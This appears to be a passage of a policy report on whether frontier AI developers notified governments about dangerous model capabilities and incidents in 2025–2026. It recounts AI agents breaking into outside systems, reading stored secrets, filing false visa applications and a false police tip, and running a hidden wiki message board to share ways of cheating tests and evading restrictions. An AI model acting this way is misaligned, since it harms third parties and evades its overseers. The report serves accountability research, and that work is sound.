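It is therefore unknown whether Anthropic sent a separate notice and, if so, when, to whom and what it said. A researcher could file a Freedom of Information Act request with the Commerce and Energy departments for any notice about Opus 4 from May 2025. The departments might withhold the contents, but they would have less reason to withhold the date. If neither had a record, Anthropic might still have notified another agency. Anthropic could also answer the question in one sentence, without revealing anything about the biology.

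### ChatGPT agent

On July 17, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. It was the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI's decision was also precautionary. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is OpenAI's definition of High. But its previous models had already been "on the cusp", and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over the threshold.

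The tests fit that description. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. The agent did no better than o3 on virology questions that o3 usually got wrong. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version without safeguards. They found that it approached a specialist's level when answering questions but was weaker at carrying out tasks. Some of its errors could have wasted months of work and thousands of dollars for a moderately experienced user.

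No single test result shows when the agent reached the High threshold, so a clause triggered by a decisive test might never have required a notice. If the trigger had been the decision to apply High safeguards, the clause would have required a notice by July 17 at the latest.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk, and the company's internal Safety Advisory Group found that the agent had them. The Future of Life Institute found no commitment by OpenAI to notify a government, so the company probably broke no promise even if it told no government. The system card says OpenAI may notify law enforcement in extreme cases, but this applies to users who try to build a biological threat, not to the model's capabilities.

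The US and UK governments had access to ChatGPT agent or its safeguards before launch, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025). UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May, including those built for the agent. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of models with some protections removed, and internal guidance on biological misuse. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. People working that closely on the safeguards very likely knew that OpenAI was preparing for a High model. OpenAI had also said publicly in June that it expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology.

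The evidence that the US government was told is weaker. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT agent, which helped it understand how the system was built. It later attacked the released version and found two security flaws that, combined with a method of hijacking the agent, let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. Finding software flaws does not require knowing how OpenAI rated the agent's biological capabilities. OpenAI also says that CAISI had evaluated its models' chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year, but does not say whether those evaluations included ChatGPT agent.

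Britain's grade is "tested". The US grade is "engaged" because OpenAI mentions CAISI's security tests only for the released version and does not link CAISI's biological evaluations to this model. OpenAI does not say in its post whether either institute learned of the High decision before the public did. It also does not say whether it told the White House or a security agency, but an account of technical testing would not normally mention them.

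OpenAI repeated the pattern in August, when it decided to treat gpt-5-thinking, GPT-5's reasoning model, as High in biology and chemistry. UK AISI continued to work on the safeguards through that release, so the British grade is the same.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

On August 1, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its main model that spends longer reasoning. Google reported in the model card that Deep Think had reached the early warning threshold for the first Critical Capability Level (CCL) covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google sets these warning thresholds below the CCLs so that it has time to investigate before a model reaches one.

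The February 2025 framework was in force at the time, and its "aim to share" promise applied only to models that had reached a CCL. Google could therefore have found that its model was approaching the ability to help someone build a weapon, told no official, and still complied with its own policy.

Google's public statements describe a general relationship with government testers but don't establish that UK AISI had Deep Think before its release. In December 2025, Google said it had worked with the institute since its founding in 2023 to test Google's most capable models. Earlier that year, however, it told *Time* magazine that it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model in March. The grade is therefore "engaged", and it would rise to "tested" if either institute confirmed that it had examined Deep Think before August 1.

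The evidence of testing is better for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November after giving UK AISI early access. But Google concluded that the model had not reached the CCL for weapons, so there was no crossing to report. It remains unknown whether Google later decided that Deep Think had reached the CCL, and whether it told any government about the warning.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 without a safety report. It published a model card on August 20, together with the final version of its Risk Management Framework, which until then had existed only as a draft. By then the public had been using the model for six weeks.

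According to the card, Grok 4 scored well above human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists average only about 22% on this test, and Anthropic found that even Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it had released under the ASL-2 Standard, exceeded that score, so Grok 4's result is less alarming than it sounds. xAI added filters to block questions about biological and chemical weapons.

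xAI had no equivalent of Anthropic's ASL-3 decision or OpenAI's High decision. Its main criterion for release was that the model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions. This measures whether the safeguards work, so a model could become much more knowledgeable about pathogens without failing, provided that it kept refusing. Even a strict clause tied to this criterion would not have required a notice about Grok 4's virology score. The framework did mention immediately notifying law enforcement of an imminent threat of serious harm, but a test score is not an imminent threat.

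The provisional grade is "silent", because no one has established that CAISI or UK AISI tested Grok 4 before release. The Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million five days after the launch, so xAI was certainly in contact with the US government, but the contract does not show that anyone discussed biological risk. xAI may have briefed officials privately during negotiations, and neither side would have had to disclose it.

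### Whether an outside reviewer checked

An independent reviewer with access to Anthropic's records could have settled the most important of these cases. Anthropic promised a yearly outside review in its policy, probably starting with version 2.0 in October 2024, since the changelog in version 2.2 does not list the promise as a later addition. If so, the first review was due around October 2025.

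Anthropic's update log lists no such review before the company replaced the policy in February 2026. If one took place, its findings on the notification clause are not public. The review was also meant to cover only the policy's "main procedural commitments", and Anthropic had not said whether the clause was one of them.

That autumn, METR reviewed Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which assessed the risk that Opus 4 would take harmful actions on its own. Anthropic published the review as a trial of a possible future accountability process. The review did not examine whether Anthropic had notified the government in May. OpenAI, Google and xAI had no clause that clearly applied, so a compliance reviewer would have had little to check at those companies.

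## Checking the notices of 2026

No notification clause required a warning about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although each company described its model as unusually good at hacking. US officials were in contact with the developers about both models. Notices about incidents came long after the events, mainly because developers took weeks or months to discover what their models had done.

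### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced limited testing of Mythos Preview on April 7, six weeks after it replaced the policy that contained its notification clause. SOFX reports that the company shared the model with only a small group of large firms, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, because of concerns that hackers could use it. Even the old clause might not have covered that risk, since Anthropic had set no capability threshold for cyberattacks. The executive order asking developers for early access came in June. So in April, no published promise, federal statute or executive order required Anthropic to warn US officials.

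The best-documented contact concerned who would receive the model. According to two unnamed White House officials quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations some weeks before the June export control order, and officials approved it. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more already had access, and the officials say the company took days to name them. Anthropic revoked access for one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

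A person close to Anthropic told the same reporters that the company had not withheld the name and had shared it with national security partners. The two sides also disagree about when the administration first threatened export controls. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says the threat came a couple of weeks before the order and links it to this customer, while the person close to Anthropic says it came on June 12, the day of the order.

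On the scale used for the 2025 cases, the US evidence rates as "engaged". Officials reviewed a list of recipients, but neither account gives the date Anthropic first briefed them on Mythos's capabilities. They could have learned about those capabilities from Anthropic's public warnings.

The dispute also shows how quickly a notice can go out of date. The list of 111 was probably accurate when Anthropic sent it, and misleading once another 50 organisations had access. A drafter could require the developer to name each new recipient before giving it the model. Under that requirement, officials could have objected to the telecommunications company before it received the model.

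### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

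OpenAI's announcement about Astra gave everyone advance warning at the same time. The company wrote that it "will work with relevant government agencies" to test the model, which leaves open whether any agency already knew. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI did not cite any duty to notify a government, and the Future of Life Institute had found none in OpenAI's policies the previous November.

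On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical after the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release, but did not mention notifying a government. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the model was coming soon but declined to give a time frame. AFP reported that the release began on September 3.

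These dates make Astra a real test of the triggers that a clause might use:

| Trigger | Date | Time left before release |
|---|---|---|
| Developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold | August 6 | 28 days |
| Formal decision that it has | September 1 | 2 days |
| Finding that risk remains after safeguards | Never, because OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient | – |

OpenAI's later tests supported the August warning, so the earliest trigger would not have caused a false alarm. A clause triggered only by the formal designation would have given officials a weekday or two to act on a model that OpenAI had been worried about for almost a month.

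OpenAI could not safely publish everything an official would need, such as the weaknesses of safeguards it was still building. In the US, the evidence that officials received more than the public did is the company's own use of the word "tested". Sam Altman has said that OpenAI submitted Astra for the White House's tests, but neither OpenAI nor the White House has disclosed when.

OpenAI may also have had to file confidential documents about Astra. In its September post, it wrote that the risk of the model taking unauthorised actions applied during internal development as well as after release. SB 53 required OpenAI to include any assessment of whether this could cause a catastrophe in its regular summary of internal risk. OpenAI also had to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report once it released Astra in the EU. Outsiders cannot see either document, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI filed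 them on time.

### A dated record of the incidents

For incidents, the table below gives the dates that companies, officials and victims have made public. "Found" means the day the developer learned that its own model was responsible.

| Incident | Happened | Found | Government told | Those affected told | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | By July 23 | July 20 or 21 | July 21 |
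| Claude models break into three organisations | April onwards | July 24 | No notice reported | July 27 | July 30 |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 gets into outside systems | January | August | No notice reported | No date given | September |
| Gemini breaks into three companies | May | Late July | No date or agency given | No date given | September 18 |
| Claude submits 20 false visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 8 | October 8 | October 9 |
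| Claude sends Philadelphia police a false tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 7 | October 9 |

The State Department and the Philadelphia police were the affected parties, so one notice served both purposes. Anthropic told the White House separately on October 9.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Law enforcement first heard about this attack from the victim, Hugging Face. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems and that the company had reported the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

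OpenAI took four more days to realise that the agent was its own. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* takes its chronology from a presentation by the company. On July 16, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it was affected by the breach. On July 19, it found that its agents had attacked an internal system at OpenAI, and began cancelling the stolen credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face for help with stolen credentials that belonged to Hugging Face, and connected the two events only when it learned that these had already been cancelled.

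Tom's Hardware criticised OpenAI for taking ten days to tell Hugging Face who was behind the attack. OpenAI itself didn't know for nearly all of that time, and it published its role within about a day of finding out.

The date of OpenAI's notice to the government is less certain. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* quotes an unnamed person who said that OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach. OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed the contact without naming an agency or giving a date. The FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). The notice therefore went out by July 23, when the contact was reported, and probably not before July 20.

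OpenAI arguably should have known sooner. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company itself concluded that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored in OpenAI's systems.

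These details come from a 37-page technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, 46 days after the attack began. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent analysis the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the days when OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents and then notified officials, so no independent party has published a check on how promptly it gave notice.

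OpenAI then searched its older records. By September 25, it had notified dozens of third parties, including governments and public agencies, about possibly harmful activity, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Press reports named the departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI generally withholds the names of affected organisations to protect them, and MeriTalk's account does not date the individual notices. Details of the 83-day delay over Australia's Medicare portal are known largely because documents about it reached the Australian parliament.

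### Anthropic's July disclosure and the Gemini test

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic began on July 23, two days after OpenAI's post, and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by July 24 it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model broke into a real organisation during a hacking test run with an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

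Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on July 27. By the time it published, it had reached only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The post does not mention notifying any government. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic had promised to tell "government counterparts" about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, but that promise did not clearly apply because no user had misused the models.

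Anthropic's first search was incomplete. A much larger scan, of about 481 million transcripts, revealed a fourth incident. The incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August and published it in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. An organisation that received only the July notice would have learned about a faulty test but not about a tendency that might recur elsewhere. A clause should require a new notice when the developer's view of the cause changes this much.

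Gemini broke into three companies in May, during the same series of tests. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic had contacted Irregular on July 27, so Anthropic's review may well have exposed the Gemini breaches too. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards.

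Google confirmed the breaches only on September 18, after a report in the Wall Street Journal. It said it had informed the three companies. A spokesperson added that Google had "notified authorities", according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. That phrase does not establish which authorities Google notified, or whether it did so promptly or only just before the story appeared.

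TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping quiet for months, but it was about seven weeks, counting from Irregular's notice. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it had no need to make an announcement because the model had stopped by itself and the safety checks had worked as intended. This is unconvincing because Gemini had already entered real companies' systems when it stopped, over an internet connection that Irregular said the test should not have had.

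### False visa applications and a police tip

In October, Anthropic disclosed incidents that involved government websites directly. One of its models had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through the State Department's public form. A department official told Curi and colleagues that nobody had processed the applications and that the model had not compromised any of the department's systems. Anthropic contacted the department on October 8.

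The false homicide tip is the most precisely dated incident in the record. A model submitted it at 11:27 p.m. on July 18 through a website where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic told the police that it found the tip on September 28 and stopped the automated test responsible. It notified them on October 7. The tip had gone to spam, so investigators never saw it.

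Anthropic's list of forbidden actions for the model included logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic said that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact". It also warned that the same behaviour could do much more damage as models became more powerful, and promised to report new cases as it found them, according to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. The promise is useful, but it has no deadline and does not say who would receive the reports.

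The police called the delay "unacceptable" in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. They published their own account on October 9, before Anthropic's report. In this case, the recipient of the notice confirmed that it had arrived and gave the date.

### What prompted each notice

None of these incident notices clearly followed from a promise in a safety framework. Anthropic no longer had a notification clause, OpenAI had none that anyone had found, and Google's applied only to models that had reached a Critical Capability Level.

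None of the companies has publicly attributed any of these notices to a law, either. Cal OES decided that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and New York's act was not yet in force. The EU's AI Act is the law most likely to have required a notice. If Bastians and Herbosch are right that it required a report of the attack, and the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's deadline was July 25, five days after OpenAI realised that its models were involved. The deadline fell eight days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The Commission has confirmed only one report from OpenAI, and it concerned a different incident, on a German wiki.

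Anthropic had made contact before the Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure, so the demand did not prompt Anthropic's October notices. By then, Anthropic had also told the police that it would publish a report that Friday. The demand could still affect later notices, and it may have made Anthropic more willing to help those affected. If the White House's account is accurate, government pressure more plausibly led to the disclosure of the names of the extra organisations using Mythos.

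The Wall Street Journal's story prompted Google's public confirmation. Without the story, outsiders might still not know about the Gemini breaches, or that Google says it told the authorities.

The other notices were voluntary, and several followed another company's disclosure. Hugging Face's announcement led OpenAI to get in touch, and OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic's search probably helped Irregular find the breaches by other developers' models. A public notice can therefore lead to the discovery of incidents that a confidential one would not, because competitors learn from it what to look for.

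### Whether late discovery excuses late notice

The companies' main explanation is that they could not report what they had not found, and the delays largely support this. Where the record gives only a month, the table shows the range of possible delays.

| Incident | From event to discovery | From discovery to telling those affected | From discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 9 days | 0–1 day | 1 day |
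| Earliest of Anthropic's three break-ins | 85–114 days | 3 days | 6 days |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | At least 182 days | Unknown | Less than two months |
| Gemini break-ins | About 8–13 weeks | Unknown | About 7 weeks |
| Earliest visa application | About 4–5 months | About 10 days | About 11 days |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 11 days |

A strict deadline counted from discovery would have made little difference to the police. Under a 72-hour limit, Anthropic's notice would have been due on October 1, six days before it came, but that was still 75 days after the tip.

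The explanation doesn't cover the days after discovery. In July, Anthropic told three organisations about break-ins within three days. In the autumn, it took nine days to tell the police about one web form, though the form was presumably easier to investigate than the break-ins. Google has not explained any of its seven-week delay.

Critics also argue that developers are responsible for discovering incidents late. In KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to descriptions of the Hugging Face attack as an AI acting on its own, because people had chosen to switch off the safeguards. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute wrote on X that governments could not rely on "hoping AI companies volunteer useful safety information", as Common Dreams reported. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe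 Science & Technology has sued OpenAI over the attack. OpenAI says the lawsuit is "completely without merit".

Anthropic has conceded part of this criticism. It wrote in July that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

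A notification clause can turn this into a promise by setting a deadline for reviewing records as well as for reporting incidents. For example, a developer could write, "We will review the records of any agent that can reach the internet within seven days of each run, and notify any government body affected within three days of finding an incident." Under this clause, Anthropic would have had to review the run behind the false tip by July 25 and notify the police by July 28, 71 days earlier than it did. A review can still miss things, as Anthropic's first search did, but an outside reviewer could check whether the company did the review on time. That is easier than establishing when someone should have noticed one form among hundreds of millions of transcripts.

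## Why developers give or withhold notice

A developer usually learns what its model has done, or could do, before anyone outside the company. Telling a government has immediate drawbacks for the developer, while staying silent may never have any. When no law clearly requires notice, as with most of the incidents of 2026, the decision depends heavily on how likely others are to discover that the developer withheld it, and what would happen if they did.

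### Reasons to tell

The plainest reason to give notice is a legal duty. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit "emerging legal requirements", including SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. On July 31, two days before the European Commission's enforcement powers began, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their models' break-ins before the public knew, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. Anthropic had not mentioned notifying the Commission in its own post.

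*OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask about similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer.

Governments can also offer help that a developer can't easily buy. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its biological safeguards, and the US nuclear security agency helped Anthropic build a filter for questions about weapons. An intelligence agency might know who is trying to steal a model.

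Credit with regulators is harder to document in AI, but there is evidence from environmental law. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that American environmental regulators moved inspections away from companies that had reported their own violations, and that those companies' compliance also improved. There is no comparable evidence that customers reward an AI developer for notifying a government.

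Finally, notifying the government protects a company and its executives from being accused of a cover-up. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and disclosed the breach a year later, under a new chief executive. It then paid $148 million to settle with the states, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation.

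### Reasons to stay silent

Developers' first worry is that giving notice could cause delay. Amazon's warning about a jailbreak led to the order that took Claude Fable 5 offline for 18 days. Anthropic didn't send that warning, but any developer considering a notice about its own model can see that officials might respond with a similar order.

Giving notice can also bring more questions, so a developer that speaks first may face weeks of scrutiny that a silent rival avoids. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* relays a Euronews report that the Commission found the two companies' voluntary information insufficient and demanded much more. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says the AI Office opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, while Hardwareluxx describes only requests for information, with no finding of a breach. Anthropic received a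 demand after disclosing its break-ins in July, whereas Google did not publicly confirm the break-ins by its Gemini model until September.

Liability is a real concern, though developers may overestimate the risk. After OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, a nonprofit sued the company. But Fischer and Presta point out that the main US computer crime law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is difficult to show when an AI agent acted by itself.

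The examples of leaks and lost contracts are weaker. Australian officials' documents about the Medicare break-in became public through parliament, but no notice about an AI model is known to have leaked instructions for causing harm. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk shows how much business a developer could lose by angering the government, but that dispute was about restrictions on military use.

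A developer on bad terms with the administration in office may expect officials to use its notice against it. Anthropic, for example, gave the White House a list of organisations with access to Mythos, and the list later became part of a dispute over what the company had left out.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a developer finds that its agent broke into someone else's website, and nobody outside the company knows. Telling the government would cost $6 million in staff time, delayed work and bad publicity (all figures here are invented). If the developer stays silent and someone finds out, it will bear those costs anyway, plus $13 million in lost trust and a $1 million fine, for a total of $20 million.

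The expected cost of silence is $20 million multiplied by the chance of discovery. If that chance is 20%, silence costs $4 million on average, compared with $6 million for giving notice. Giving notice is cheaper only when the chance of discovery exceeds 30% (6 ÷ 20).

| Invented case | Cost of telling | Cost if silence is discovered | Chance of discovery | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice | Break-even chance |
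|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $6m | $20m | 20% | $4m | Silence | 30% |
| Discovery is more likely | $6m | $20m | 40% | $8m | Telling | 30% |
| Safe harbour cuts the cost of telling | $2m | $20m | 20% | $4m | Telling | 10% |
| Fine rises from $1m to $41m | $6m | $60m | 20% | $12m | Telling | 10% |

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a company from some of the consequences of what it reports. In this example, cutting the cost of giving notice by $4 million changes the break-even chance as much as raising the fine by $40 million. A $1 million fine, the maximum for a first violation in California and New York, lowers the break-even chance only from 32% to 30%.

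A fine also deters a company only as far as the company expects a regulator to impose it. If regulators imposed the $41 million fine after only half of discoveries, the break-even chance would be about 15%. Developers may well doubt that the EU will impose its much larger fines. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, considers the AI Office's staff far too small. He and three other lawmakers argue that the rules don't apply during research and testing, but the Commission says they do if a loss of control affects the EU's market.

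A company that hides a dangerous capability that has harmed nobody is probably much less likely to be found out than one that hides a break-in, because there is no victim and the evidence is in the company's own test results. If the chance of discovery were 5%, neither the safe harbour nor the higher fine alone would make reporting cheaper than staying silent. With both, staying silent would cost $3 million on average and reporting would cost $2 million.

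The comparison leaves out harm to the public, and preventing that harm is the main reason to want the notice. A company that counted only its own costs would see a $6 million loss even if its warning saved hospitals $100 million. Some executives will notify a government anyway because they think it is right.

### Evidence from data breaches and voluntary reporting

Research on hacked companies is broadly consistent with this. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed themselves with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later uncovered. In the month of discovery, share values fell by about 0.7% for disclosed attacks and 3.6% for withheld ones. If concealment explained the whole difference, companies could expect to lose more by withholding an attack than by disclosing it whenever the chance of discovery exceeded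 about 19%. But the paper also found that companies tended to withhold the more severe attacks, which would have hurt their share prices more in any case. It estimated that managers disclosed an attack once investors already thought there was a 40% chance that one had happened.

That method can't count attacks that nobody discovered. The FBI avoided this problem when it secretly entered the systems of Hive, a gang that locked victims' computers and demanded ransoms. For seven months, agents could see whom the gang had attacked. In January 2023 the FBI's director said that only about 20% of the victims had reported anything to law enforcement. The FBI had obtained the keys to unlock victims' files, and it identified and helped many who had not reported. A developer whose own agent committed a break-in has more reason to keep quiet than these victims did.

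Voluntary reporting increases when companies know what they will get in return. The US Justice Department has long offered leniency to members of price-fixing cartels who confess. In 1993 it made leniency automatic for the first company to come forward before an investigation began. According to the department, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, examined two decades of cases and found that discoveries jumped after the change and later fell below their earlier level, which is consistent with the offer first exposing existing cartels and then discouraging new ones.

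Leniency for cartel members who confess works partly because each member fears that another will confess first. An AI developer has less reason for this fear because outsiders usually don't share its secrets. Irregular's tests were an exception, since one contractor knew about break-ins by several developers' models.

Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that inspections matter as well as leniency. They studied a US programme that reduces penalties for companies that report their own environmental violations. Facilities were more likely to report if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and also if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. A purely voluntary AI scheme would have only the immunity.

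### The German wiki

Between May 11 and July 2, 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers, as a message board. Four researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents, according to a report by the Spanish news agency EFE carried by Swissinfo. The agents shared ways to cheat on tests and get around OpenAI's restrictions. When the site's moderator began deleting pages, the agents made backups.

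Reuters revealed the episode on September 4 in a story carried by NDTV as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. Four people familiar with the matter said some investigators had wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

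OpenAI acknowledged the "wiki incident" the next day. Its statement said that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment (*OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour*, The Straits Times, 2026). According to CNA, the company later said it had not disclosed the activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

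OpenAI's explanation is partly reasonable. Anyone could edit the wiki, so posting there did not require a break-in. But the researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site, which Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London considered attempted hacking. OpenAI disputed this. Publishing a general type of misbehaviour also does not tell a website's owner that it has happened to their site. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a pattern in which OpenAI publishes categories of risk and withholds instances.

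It is unclear whether OpenAI told the EU about the wiki. When reporters asked about the wiki on September 7, a Commission spokesman confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from the company. EFE and Nolan took this to be a report about the wiki, but the spokesman did not identify the incident in his quoted remarks. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki, nor a third episode in which outside researchers accused OpenAI's agents of trying to exploit a flaw in RubyGems, a software registry. OpenAI said it could not confirm that accusation.

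If OpenAI's officials thought the wiki would stay unnoticed, they misjudged the odds. A capability test leaves no public trace, but the agents had left their messages on a public website, where two of the researchers found them while searching the internet for signs of stray agents.

On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, along with six reports. Employees can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. This should make disclosure faster and more routine, but the people who decide still work for the company that disclosure could harm.

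### Remedies

A safe harbour reduces the legal risk of notifying the government. For example, the 2022 law behind CISA's pending cyber rule generally bars regulators from taking action against a company based solely on what it reported, and nobody can sue the company merely for reporting. The law still allows action based on other evidence. The environmental programme that Short and Toffel studied has stricter conditions. A company must report a violation within 21 days of discovering it, before regulators would probably have found out, and must fix the problem. An AI safe harbour should likewise protect only prompt and complete notices, or a developer could gain immunity by sending a vague one. It should also leave victims free to claim compensation.

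A safe harbour can't remove every reason to withhold notice. Officials will not promise to leave a dangerous model on the market just because its developer was honest about the danger, so developers would still fear another Fable order. Published criteria and a time limit for such orders would help more.

Whistleblower protection makes it more likely that withheld notice will be discovered. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. The protection applies if the employee reasonably believes that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass reports to their directors at least quarterly, which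 makes it harder for directors to claim ignorance.

These protections cover only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and they do not cover talking to journalists, which is how the wiki story came out. An employee who reported the wiki messages to the attorney general would have needed grounds to think that the messages involved a catastrophic risk or broke the act. Broader California law protects employees who report suspected violations of other laws, but OpenAI may not have broken any. A state could fix this by protecting anyone, including contractors, who reports that a developer has broken its own published promise to notify a government.

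Outside auditors also make discovery more likely. They matter most for capability findings, which outsiders can't find on the internet. The White House accord calls for external audits, but Fischer and Presta describe the accord as part of the companies' self-governance. An auditor would have to be free to choose what to examine, and METR and Redwood did not have that freedom when they reviewed the Hugging Face attack.

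Mutual commitments between developers reduce the disadvantage of reporting first. If Anthropic and Google had both promised to report break-ins within three days of discovery, Anthropic would have had less reason to fear being the only one to report in July. But each company would have to trust the others to report incidents that nobody else can see. Developers that share a testing contractor could instead authorise it to notify the government directly about any incident in its tests, so that no developer could withhold notice while another gave it.

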